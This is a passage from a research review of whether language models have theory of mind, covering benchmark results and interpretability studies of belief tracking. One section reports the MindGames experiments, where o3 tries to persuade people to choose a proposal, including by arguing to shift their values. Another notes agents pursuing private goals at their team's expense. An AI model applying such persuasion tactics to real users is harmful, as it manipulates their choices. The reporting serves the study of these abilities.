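The full program fitted best in both tasks, which is some evidence of coherence. But 60% agreement is low when there are only two options. The full program chooses the nearer container or the earlier film in 85% of cases, because a longer walk or wait is worthwhile only if the man thinks the easy option offers nothing he likes. So always choosing the earlier film, whatever the man thought, would have matched the full program better than GPT-4o did.

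GPT-4o's predictions should also have been the same in matching cases of the two tasks, but their correlation was only 0.48. Some of the difference may come from the wording. In *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks*, Muchovej, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier version in which they asked which container the man "would" take fruit from but which film he "should" go to. The prompt also gave the films' real genres, so the model might have treated "should" as a request for advice and picked the film he would enjoy, whatever he believed about it.

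The tasks also differ in whether a person can avoid what he dislikes. A man who dislikes oranges can take an apple from a mixed box, but a man who dislikes romance can't avoid it in a film that combines romance and action, so he might sensibly wait for a pure action film. However, this affects only two of the 27 combinations of belief and desire.

### From the action back to the mind

Muchovej and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the man's choice and asked it to infer his desires from his beliefs, his beliefs from his desires, or both at once. Its inferences about beliefs were similar in the two tasks, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.39 when it inferred both, and only 0.18 for desires, which are closer to motives than beliefs are.

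This may be partly because beliefs are easier to guess than preferences. The prompts always gave the real contents or genres, so GPT-4o could often assume the man believed the truth, but it had no similar clue to what he liked.

Other tests have a similar imbalance. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) checked eight sets of theory-of-mind questions for shortcuts, meaning rules that give the right answer without reasoning about minds, and found them in four. Questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable, and questions about intentions were much less so. In one set, 95% of the questions could be answered with a rule based on where an object was when a certain character left.

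Training a model on questions with shortcuts can make it worse at other questions. When Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM's stories, its score on them rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on a different set of belief questions fell from 44% to about 35%.

To test consistency, Muchovej and colleagues used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o should infer if it relied on its own action predictions. In the fruit task, its actual inferences had no positive correlation with the calculated ones. In the film task, the correlation was 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. Desires were therefore the most consistent in the film task, even though they carried over worst between tasks.

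GPT-4o might have linked predictions and inferences in some way other than Bayes' rule. A more lenient test therefore added each inferred mental state to the story and checked whether GPT-4o then predicted what the man had done. The table shows how often it did.

| What GPT-4o inferred | Fruit | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 78% | 81% |
| Desires | 58% | 83% |
| Both | 56% | 89% |

A model that ignored the man's choice when making its inference would pass half the time, because every case appeared once with each choice. The scores of 58% and 56% in the fruit task are barely better than that.

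Muchovej and colleagues expected scores near 100%, which is too high a standard for inferring desires. Suppose the man believes that the nearby box holds both fruits but crosses the room anyway. No combination of likes and dislikes would make this sensible, but GPT-4o still had to give one. Even the full program could find a suitable desire in only 72% of the fruit cases. When GPT-4o inferred beliefs and desires together, it could choose a combination that fitted the action, so its score of 56% is harder to excuse, although that is 10 right out of only 18 cases.

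GPT-4o's predictions may contain more information about desires than its direct answers reflect. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a system that puts language models inside an explicit inverse-planning procedure. Using GPT-4o, the system inferred preferences that correlated at 0.94 with those from an ideal calculation, which was better than asking the models directly or telling them to reason step by step.

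### How far the result extends

Nobody gave the consistency test to people, whose explanations may not always fit their predictions either. Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and used its next-token probabilities as its answers. Their method overestimates the probability of "dislikes", which GPT-4o splits into two tokens. They doubt that the overestimate changed the results much, since it affected both tasks.

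The study could not test models that don't reveal these probabilities, such as Claude 3.5. Researchers could instead ask such a model each question many times and count its answers, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with a newer model or a reasoning model.

Newer models might well do better. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a test in which models estimate how likely someone is to look in each of several containers after the containers have moved. GPT-5 was almost perfect, while GPT-4o was erratic and sometimes chose whichever container now stood where the original had been. But the test only covers predictions of what someone will do, so it does not show whether GPT-5's explanations of actions would fit its predictions.

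### Reasoning in both directions

BigToM, a larger set of questions, also tests reasoning in both directions. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues built it from a causal graph that links what people perceive, believe, want and do, as described in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). In one story, a barista named Noor wants to make a drink with oat milk and fills a pitcher with it. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in another. GPT-4 wrote 200 stories of this kind, and the researchers combined parts of the stories to make 5,000 test items.

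Some questions require reasoning forward along the graph, from what Noor saw to what she believes or will do, and others require reasoning backward, from what she did to what she believes. The table shows GPT-4's results when the story did not state her initial belief.

| Question | She has a true belief | She has a false belief | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does she believe, given what she saw? | 99% | 98% | 97% |
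| What will she do, given what she saw? | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| What does she believe, given what she did? | 86% | 53% | 40% |

People also found the backward questions hard, scoring 82% when the belief was true and 72% when it was false. An action often leaves some doubt about whether the person noticed the change. Most of the other models Gandhi and colleagues tested did far worse than chance, so they consistently attributed the wrong belief.

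Giving GPT-4 an example with the reasoning written out raised the share of backward pairs it got completely right from 40% to 58%. Gandhi and colleagues warn that copying the example's reasoning is usually enough to solve the task, so the gain may not reflect a better understanding of minds. Their main questions also don't test whether a model can infer motives, since the story says what the person wants.

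The forward gap has largely closed. *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that even small models now do almost perfectly on most of BigToM but still have trouble with the backward questions. De Haan and colleagues collected results in which reasoning models score 95% to 99% on BigToM, but these results do not separate the two directions. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash only on forward questions about belief, so it is unclear how well the best models now reason backward.

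Training can also raise BigToM scores without showing that a model reasons causally. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a rule before answering, such as "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, she will use it". A 14-billion-parameter model's BigToM score rose from 82.1% to 94.0%, but it reached 93.4% when trained on the answers alone, so the rules added only 0.6 percentage points.

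Writing rules helped more than free-form reasoning across four tests, including BigToM. However, the training rewarded correct answers and the right format, not correct rules. When Oh and colleagues gave the smallest models' rules to GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy fell. Those smallest models may have answered correctly for reasons other than the rules they wrote.

### Knowing what someone doesn't know

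*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models use what they infer about a person's mind to predict her behaviour. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary takes the can to the supermarket cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and whether paying would be reasonable. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model has to infer that Mary cannot see into a closed can.

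The table gives results from the latest version of the study. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

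GPT-4o almost always answered correctly that people like Mary did not know about the problem, but it usually judged their actions as though they did. Asking whether the action was reasonable is somewhat ambiguous, because buying mouldy chips looks like a mistake in hindsight. Asking what Mary will do avoids this ambiguity, and most models did badly on that question too.

Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour to only 62.8%. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away because the toolbox was dangerous, without considering that he didn't know about the snake.

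Reminding a model of its own answer about what the person knew helped much more. GPT-4o's score on predicting behaviour rose to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose to 96.9%. These models could use a belief to predict an action when reminded of it, but often failed to do so unprompted. Some of the improvement may come from the reminder being a hint that the belief matters. On judging whether behaviour was reasonable, Claude reached 84.1% with the reminder, but GPT-4o reached only 42.2%.

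The gap between recognising what people know and predicting what they will do persists in small models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B recognised what people knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Showing the model a solved example raised it to 66.0%, but lowered the model's score on judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. This drop suggests that the example did not teach the model to use beliefs more generally.

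The size of the gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, the three models were at most 8.5 percentage points better at recognising attitudes than at answering more complicated questions about belief. For DynToM, which follows people's changing mental states over several scenes, Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states. Llama still answered only 22.0% of the questions correctly, and the best of the three answered 42.2%. A reminder may therefore be enough when one belief leads to one action, but not when a model has to work out how several mental states affect one another. Saxena and colleagues did not test any of the leading models, and GPT-5's 64.4% on behaviour is more than a year old.

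## Can language models use a person's motives when they interact?

A shopper who knows that Mary's can of Pringles is mouldy can predict that she will pay for it, but he can also tell her about the mould or offer her a different can. To choose well, he has to consider what she believes and wants and how his words would change that. Researchers call this planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model of someone's mind during an interaction to choose how to change their beliefs or desires.

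### Why changing a mind is a harder test

Ho and colleagues give the example of Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict where he will go just from knowing where he last saw it, as in the story of Maxi and his chocolate.

Getting him to go south is harder, because Grace has to change something that produces his choice. If she gets him to look out of a south window, he will see the truck and change his mind.

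She may also have to come up with a plan she has never seen work. If she wants to keep the truck secret from their colleague Luke, she can announce that someone is giving away T-shirts in the south car park. Both men will believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he will go and find the truck. She would be unlikely to get this idea from a record of what usually happens before Harold goes south.

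Even a successful intervention may not come from a causal model. Grace might keep using a certain phrase because Harold smiles when she does, without considering why he smiles. Ho and colleagues call this a habit, and they leave open how to distinguish it from planning. The problem is worse for language models because they learn from a lot of persuasive writing and may have picked up arguments that work on most people. A good test therefore needs someone who isn't persuaded by the usual arguments.

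### The MindGames task

Moore and colleagues designed such a test, called MindGames. A persuader exchanges messages with a target, who has to choose one of three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and prefers the proposal whose combined effects best fit those preferences.

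The table shows a simple game that fits the rules. The persuader wants the target to choose A. The target likes all three things, so each rise counts as 1 and each fall as −1.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C, since it keeps its earlier choice in a tie |
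| Also that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader loses by saying nothing, by only praising A, and by telling the target everything. To win, she has to reveal two particular facts and hold back two others. If she revealed *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, her chance of winning would be

(7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> × [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>]

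The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the second is the chance of then including both helpful ones. The result is highest at six facts, where it is only 7.5%.

In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued; in the rest, she had to ask or guess. The target in the first experiment was a program that Moore and colleagues call a rational bot. It answered questions truthfully and accepted any facts it was given, but it gave no information unless asked and ignored rhetoric.

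OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65% of games when it could see the bot's knowledge and values. When it could not, it won only 6%, no better than revealing facts at random. The 124 human persuaders won 22% of games with this information and 29% without it, though some won every game and others won none.

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while the model asked 4.7 and revealed 5.3. In one game, o3 began by praising a proposal for speeding up development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked. o3 did not ask how the bot felt about either until its fourth message. One person who won started by asking the bot what it was choosing and what it liked and disliked.

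### When the target is a person

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as targets. Moore and colleagues told them what to value and paid them for choosing accordingly. In the third, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often persuaders won.

| Target | o3, values shown | o3, values hidden | People, values shown | People, values hidden |
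|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| Person with own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against human targets, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders when it could see the target's values. Its smaller leads when the values were hidden could be due to chance. The samples were small, especially in the third experiment, where o3's results come from 18 games with values shown and 23 with values hidden.

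The samples shrank because Moore and colleagues left out every game in which the target's first choice did not fit the target's values. This removed 61% of the completed games in the third experiment. Many targets may have found the task confusing, since the same rule removed half the completed games in the second experiment, where the values were on the screen. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that surveys are a poor guide to what people want.

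When values were hidden in the second experiment, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the rational bot, given the same information, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of these games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

Human targets were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they were more cooperative. They could mention what they wanted without being asked, and might pick the persuader's preferred proposal if two seemed equally good. Their choices were almost never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and were better in 19% of games, so mistakes alone don't explain why they were easier to persuade.

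In the third experiment, persuaders could also try to change what the target valued. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. This argument could influence the target's motives even if o3 didn't know what they were.

Moore and colleagues conclude that success at persuasion is not evidence of planning theory of mind. This is also true of people, who asked only 1.3 questions per game in the third experiment when values were hidden. People seem to have planned carefully against the bot because nothing else worked, and to have relied on easier methods with other people.

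### What does o3's failure mean?

Moore and colleagues think people and the model o3 showed different styles of theory of mind in the first experiment. People seem to have a causal model of the target, so they notice what they do not know and ask about it. o3 seems to rely on associations, which are enough to match proposals to a list of preferences but not to work out which preferences it needs to discover.

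They acknowledge that the results do not establish this. The model might be poor at planning several steps ahead, or at keeping track of who knows what. The bot was also an unusual partner because it never volunteered relevant information, whereas people do in most of the conversations that language models learn from. Finally, the bot used another language model, GPT-4o, to recognise questions and facts in the persuader's messages, and GPT-4o may have misclassified some.

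o3's 65% win rate in the games with values shown is also hard to explain by association alone. To win that often, o3 had to work out what the bot would choose after learning each fact, and avoid facts that would make the third proposal more attractive. This requires predicting how a change in the bot's beliefs will affect its choice, given its desires. But o3 was given those desires in a list, and the bot chose by simple addition, so the task required less understanding of people than most real persuasion would.

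An earlier study offers a clue about what went wrong when values were hidden. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, gave the same task to o1-preview, an older reasoning model. It won 78% of games with values shown and about 20% with values hidden. They then tried several changes to the hidden version, with 20 games for each:

- Telling the model that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help.
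- Including an example of a successful game raised its success rate to 60%.
- Making it choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact raised its success rate to 80%.

o1-preview could evidently use the answers once it had asked the right questions. Its main problem was failing to ask them. Models without extended reasoning also asked more questions after these changes but did not win more often, so failing to ask was not their only problem.

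Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is part of theory of mind, because a persuader with a good understanding of the target would notice what was missing from it. This is reasonable, but a language model might also fail to ask because its training rewarded long, informative replies. That habit would be easier to correct than the lack of a causal model, and the jump to 80% after a change of format suggests it was at least part of the problem. Moore and colleagues did not report the same changes for o3.

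### Predicting an opponent without beating it

Some models fail to use even a correct prediction. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond well to it. They measure literal theory of mind by how often a model's predictions are right, and functional theory of mind by regret, or how many fewer points the model earns than a player who always makes the best response.

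In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, such as rock. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response earns 1 point per round, while choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret (the shortfall from the best response) is 1 per round. The table compares some of the models with a simple program that learned by trial and error. The last column shows what each player's regret would have been if it had always played the move that beats the one it predicted.

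| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Distilled DeepSeek R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 almost always predicted the opponent's move correctly, yet played little better than chance. Mixing the three moves evenly is the safest strategy against a skilled opponent, but against one who always plays rock, it misses the chance to win every round by playing paper. Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 what the opponent was about to do, its regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the program, which had to learn this for itself.

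By contrast, the distilled version of DeepSeek R1, a smaller model trained on the original's output, played very well but predicted poorly. Its training in reasoning may have weakened its ability to predict. It also played worse against an opponent that reacted to previous moves, with its regret rising to 0.91. So in these models, which are now old, neither ability reliably indicated the other.

Counting moves is enough to predict a player that always chooses rock, without considering its motives. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they want to measure whether a model adapts to others, whatever method it uses. Their test can therefore show that a model fails to use its predictions, but passing it is not evidence of a causal model of the other player. *Agentic Large Language Models* also uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between predicting what others will do and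 acting on those predictions.

### GPT-5 in two games of strategy

More recent models can do much better in such games. Sohail and colleagues compared 2,099 runs of several language models with 251 people in two games against computer opponents that adapted to the player.

In the first game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns more by anticipating inspections. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Most other models earned less, but they improved when the researchers asked them to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and GPT-4.1 then matched people. Gemini's earnings rose with this prompt even though its predictions were worse than chance, so better prediction was not the only reason for the improvement. Groups that changed their choices more often tended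 to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by making models less repetitive.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of decision-making to the players' choices. In the model that best described both people and GPT-5, a player considers how her choices will affect what the employer expects. In simulations, this model reproduced how often GPT-5 worked, but it switched between working and shirking less often than GPT-5 did.

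The second game was rock-paper-scissors against three opponents. The simplest did not anticipate the player's reasoning, and the other two anticipated it to increasing depth. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. According to one of the fitted models, GPT-5 usually reasoned one step further than each opponent. People clearly did this only against the simplest one.

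GPT-5 had one advantage in the comparison: it could read a list of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. The evidence about depth of reasoning is weaker than the evidence about scores. It excludes almost half the rounds because the fitted model gave no clear result for them, and players who seemed to adapt better did not reliably score higher.

### Why both results can be true

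The opponents in these games reveal something about their strategy with every move, so GPT-5 did not have to ask them anything. It also knew the rules and payoffs and only had to work out how the opponent chose. In terms of the earlier mathematics, GPT-5 was given the reward function and had to infer the planner.

In MindGames with hidden values, the bot always chooses the proposal with the best total according to its values, but the persuader does not know those values, and the bot reveals them only if asked. A model that is excellent at finding patterns in what it has seen could still lose, because it first has to realise that it lacks information about the bot's motives and then ask for it.

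A colleague's habits may be obvious after a few weeks, but whether she would rather have a promotion or more free time may not be clear until someone asks her. An assistant that watched her closely but never asked could become good at predicting her working day and still suggest the wrong job.

The difference may also be partly due to the models, since Moore and colleagues tested o3 and Sohail and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5. Testing GPT-5 or a successor on the hidden version of MindGames would help separate the two explanations.

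### Newer models in teams

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and two Gemini models, on tasks that teams of two or more AI agents carry out in a simulated house. Each agent knows different things, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows.

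No model completed any of the hard tasks in all three attempts. This is a strict standard, but the models also succeeded in only 3% to 8% of single attempts, though they correctly answered an average of 45% of the questions about what others knew. The tasks were possible, because Juneja and colleagues kept only those that agents could complete when everyone had all the information. The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one, an agent told its partners which cabinet to use only after they had put the object in the wrong place.

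The gap partly reflects how the hard tasks were made. An AI agent wrote them from a set of examples, 90% of which current models had failed. For the standard tasks, that share was 80%, and the two Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. One succeeded in 42.5% of attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. As in rock-paper-scissors, a model could act well without correctly describing what the others knew.

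Half the tasks gave agents private goals alongside the shared one. Some agents announced their goals immediately, which made it easy for others to block them, and some pursued their goals at the team's expense. To do better, an agent would have to consider what its partners wanted as well as what they knew, but the questions at the end covered only knowledge.

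## What happens inside a language model when it tracks a belief?

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of how it reached them, and Ned Block argued that very different processes could produce the same answers. Researchers have therefore begun to examine the processes themselves. They can do this only with open models, and the ones they have studied are much less capable than today's best.

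A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the layer updates using the lists for earlier tokens. Attention heads move information from one token to another. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model used in several of these studies, has 48 layers with 40 heads in each. The activations at the last token determine what the model writes next, so anything in a story that affects the answer has to reach that position.

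### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple statistical classifier trained to read a fact from a model's activations. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes to study how Mistral-7B processes BigToM's stories, such as the one about Noor and the oat milk. They gave the model a story followed by a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk. For each attention head, they trained one probe to detect whether the statement was true and another to detect whether Noor believed it. The probes for truth worked on many heads. The probes for Noor's belief failed on most heads, but were over 80% accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

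Zhu and colleagues describe the record of what is true as the model's own belief. That goes beyond the evidence, because they trained the probe only on the facts of the story.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, in the shop example, an observer can tell where the woman is going from her large bag, but the bag is not the reason she is going there.

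In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how a language model separates belief from reality, using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From the activations at a colour word, a probe could tell with perfect accuracy whether that colour was part of Anna's belief or of reality. The researchers then found the small part of those activations that controls the model's answer, and replaced it with the same part from a sentence about another colour. This changed answers about reality almost as much as answers about Anna's belief. The part that controls the answer therefore stores a colour without marking whether it is the believed colour or the real one.

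The model chooses between belief and reality later, at the end of the question. When Steele and colleagues removed the relevant part of the activations there, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on the belief questions fell from 96% to zero. Removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference. Relying on the probe alone would have led researchers to look for this choice in the wrong place.

Zhu and colleagues also shifted the activations of the most informative attention heads in various directions while Mistral-7B answered questions about what people like Noor believed. The table shows how often the model answered correctly.

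| Change to the activations | True belief | False belief | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards "she believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "she believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Pushing the model towards "she believes it" had almost no effect, although probes could read that information. Pushing it along the direction that contrasted her belief with the facts doubled the score on false beliefs. The same direction also raised the false-belief score from 30% to 40% on questions about what someone would do.

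The results for another model, DeepSeek-7B, call for caution. The same kind of push raised its score on false beliefs from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where the model got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. The push had mostly made the model expect false beliefs more often. The large rise in the last column for Mistral-7B is better evidence that Mistral-7B uses this information to tell the two cases apart.

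### Looking up what someone believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps a model takes from a story to an answer, mainly in Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains.

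The model might simply store the fact that Carla believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found a more roundabout procedure, which they call a lookback:

1. The model labels each character, container and drink by its order of appearance.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup alongside the label for the second drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it brings their labels to the end of the text and uses them to find the matching entry.
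4. It retrieves the label "second drink", and a few layers later uses this to retrieve the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the last step comes from an experiment by Prakash and colleagues. They wrote another story with the characters in the opposite order and with new drinks, so that the correct answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the last token from this story into the original one. The model answered "tea" when they copied activations from a layer after the 56th, but "beer" when they copied them from layers 34 to 52. Beer was the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either story, so the activations at layers 34 to 52 evidently stood for "the first drink".

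The model needs another step if one character can see the other. When the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the activations at that sentence carry a label for this relationship, which the model later uses to look up information about Bob. By editing these activations, the researchers changed the model's answer about what Carla believed from "unknown" to the name of Bob's drink. They could not establish exactly what the model looks up, because their stories had only two characters.

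A model's answer about a character's belief does depend on what that character could see. In some of Steele and colleagues' stories, two people paint the same cup different colours, and an observer sees only one of them do it. In 99% of cases, changing which painter she saw changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer about what she believed.

Prakash and colleagues consider the lookback strong evidence that models have a systematic way of tracking beliefs. They analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, so their account may not explain the models' mistakes. Looking up an entry by its labels could also help with many tasks that don't involve beliefs, such as finding which customer ordered the coffee.

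### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested how far the machinery for beliefs is specific to beliefs. Their study, from November, used three kinds of task:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
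- **Photograph:** someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code:** a line of a computer program makes *b* a copy of the list *a*, and the next line changes *a*. What is in *b*?

In each case, a record no longer matches the world. Every task also had a version in which the record was up to date, because Alice saw the truck move, the photographer came later, or *b* was another name for *a* and so changed with it.

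Sahin and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of these texts. For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, they took the head's output at the last token of one text, put it in the same place in the model's run on the other text, and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between the two possible answers.

To find attention heads that register whether a belief is out of date, researchers paired two stories in which Alice thinks a truck is on Elm Avenue. In the first, she is wrong because she missed its move from there to Juniper Lane. In the second, she is right because she saw it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. If a head signals in the first story that her belief is out of date, putting its output into the second should push the model's answer towards Juniper Lane, which is not the answer to either story. Heads in layers 29 to 35 had this effect.

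To find heads that retrieve the answer, the researchers compared pairs of texts that differed only in the answer. The important heads were in layers 36 to 46, and only five heads mattered for both jobs. When the texts differed in both respects, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the other two comparisons (correlation 0.98).

The heads that detected outdated beliefs were mostly the same ones that detected outdated photographs and outdated copies of lists. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with those for code and 0.76 with those for photographs. These correlations show that the same heads matter, but the heads could still carry different signals in different tasks. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between outdated and up-to-date records in one task and added it to 22 of these heads during another. The table shows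 the resulting shift in answers as a percentage of the shift that the task's own signal produced.

| Task the model was answering | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than a signal from the belief task did. But the tasks overlap only partly, since the signal from the code task had much less effect on answers about photographs.

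In the stories, an outdated belief always matched the location mentioned first, so the heads might have been tracking word order. The code tasks separated these possibilities, and the heads tracked whether the list was a copy much more closely than its position. They also seemed to distinguish a copy from the original even when the question was about an item that had not changed. The signal may therefore mark something like a separate, older record rather than an outdated answer.

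How the signal affects the answer is less clear. When Sahin and colleagues changed the signal just before the retrieval heads, those heads shifted their attention between the old and new locations. In stories where Alice was right, accuracy fell from 93% to 64%. In stories where she was wrong, it fell only from 97% to 94%, about the same as after a random change. The model's preference still shifted in those stories, but usually not by enough to change the answer. Undoing the change to the retrieval heads' queries, which help determine where they attend, reversed 58% of the shift when Alice was right and 21% when she was wrong. The signal must therefore also affect the answer in other ways.

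A different model, Gemma-2-27B, showed the same division between earlier and later heads. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal determines whether the model retrieves the old value or the current one, and that the model then retrieves that value through a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found.

### Does a general mechanism count against theory of mind?

A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), also suggests that models use general machinery to track beliefs. Steele, Wen and Han studied sentences about what is true in a painting, in the past, in a hypothetical case or in someone's belief. They found the part of a model's activations that selects one of these contexts, and used it to control the model's answers about the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random change and 1 is complete control, the average was between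 0.71 and 0.89 in three model families, and belief did not stand out from the other contexts.

Nothing in the mechanism is about minds, but that doesn't necessarily mean these models have no theory of mind. Unlike a photograph, Alice's belief can change when she thinks about it or when someone lies to her, and together with her wish for tacos it leads her to go to Elm Avenue. A model that treated her belief only as an old record would do well on stories like Maxi's. But it would go wrong if Alice had not seen the truck move and had worked out that it must have, because it always goes to Juniper Lane at noon.

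On the other hand, a belief is a representation that can go out of date, so a model that uses a general method for tracking such representations can still be tracking Alice's belief. Someone who works out a restaurant bill with ordinary arithmetic is still working out the bill. Muchovej and colleagues require a theory of mind to give the same predictions when surface details change, and a mechanism that ignores those details can do this more easily. Three-year-olds also find it about as hard to reason about outdated photographs as about false beliefs.

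This reply is convincing about belief tracking. Part of the process may also be specific to minds. Before a model can treat Alice's belief as out of date, it has to work out what she saw, whereas for a photograph it has to work out when someone took it. Sahin and colleagues changed heads only at the last token, so they could have missed steps the model completed earlier in the story. Prakash and colleagues found one such step at the sentence about who could see whom. Sahin and colleagues accept that their models may have other machinery used only for beliefs.

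*Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads" in the small Pythia models that may be specific to belief. Different heads handle beliefs that a speaker states as her own and beliefs that the text attributes to someone else. Disabling the heads confirmed that they contribute to tasks involving these beliefs. To establish that they are specific to belief, researchers would also have to show that disabling them doesn't change answers about photographs and copied lists.

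In people, brain imaging has suggested more specialisation. Sahin and colleagues cite studies in which an area towards the back of the brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, maps or signs. The usual interpretation is that this area helps people reason about mental states in particular, but this is disputed. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta, for example, ask whether comparing beliefs with photographs tests theory of mind or working memory. Like a probe, imaging also records activity without changing it, so an area could be more active during stories about beliefs even if it does nothing specific to beliefs.

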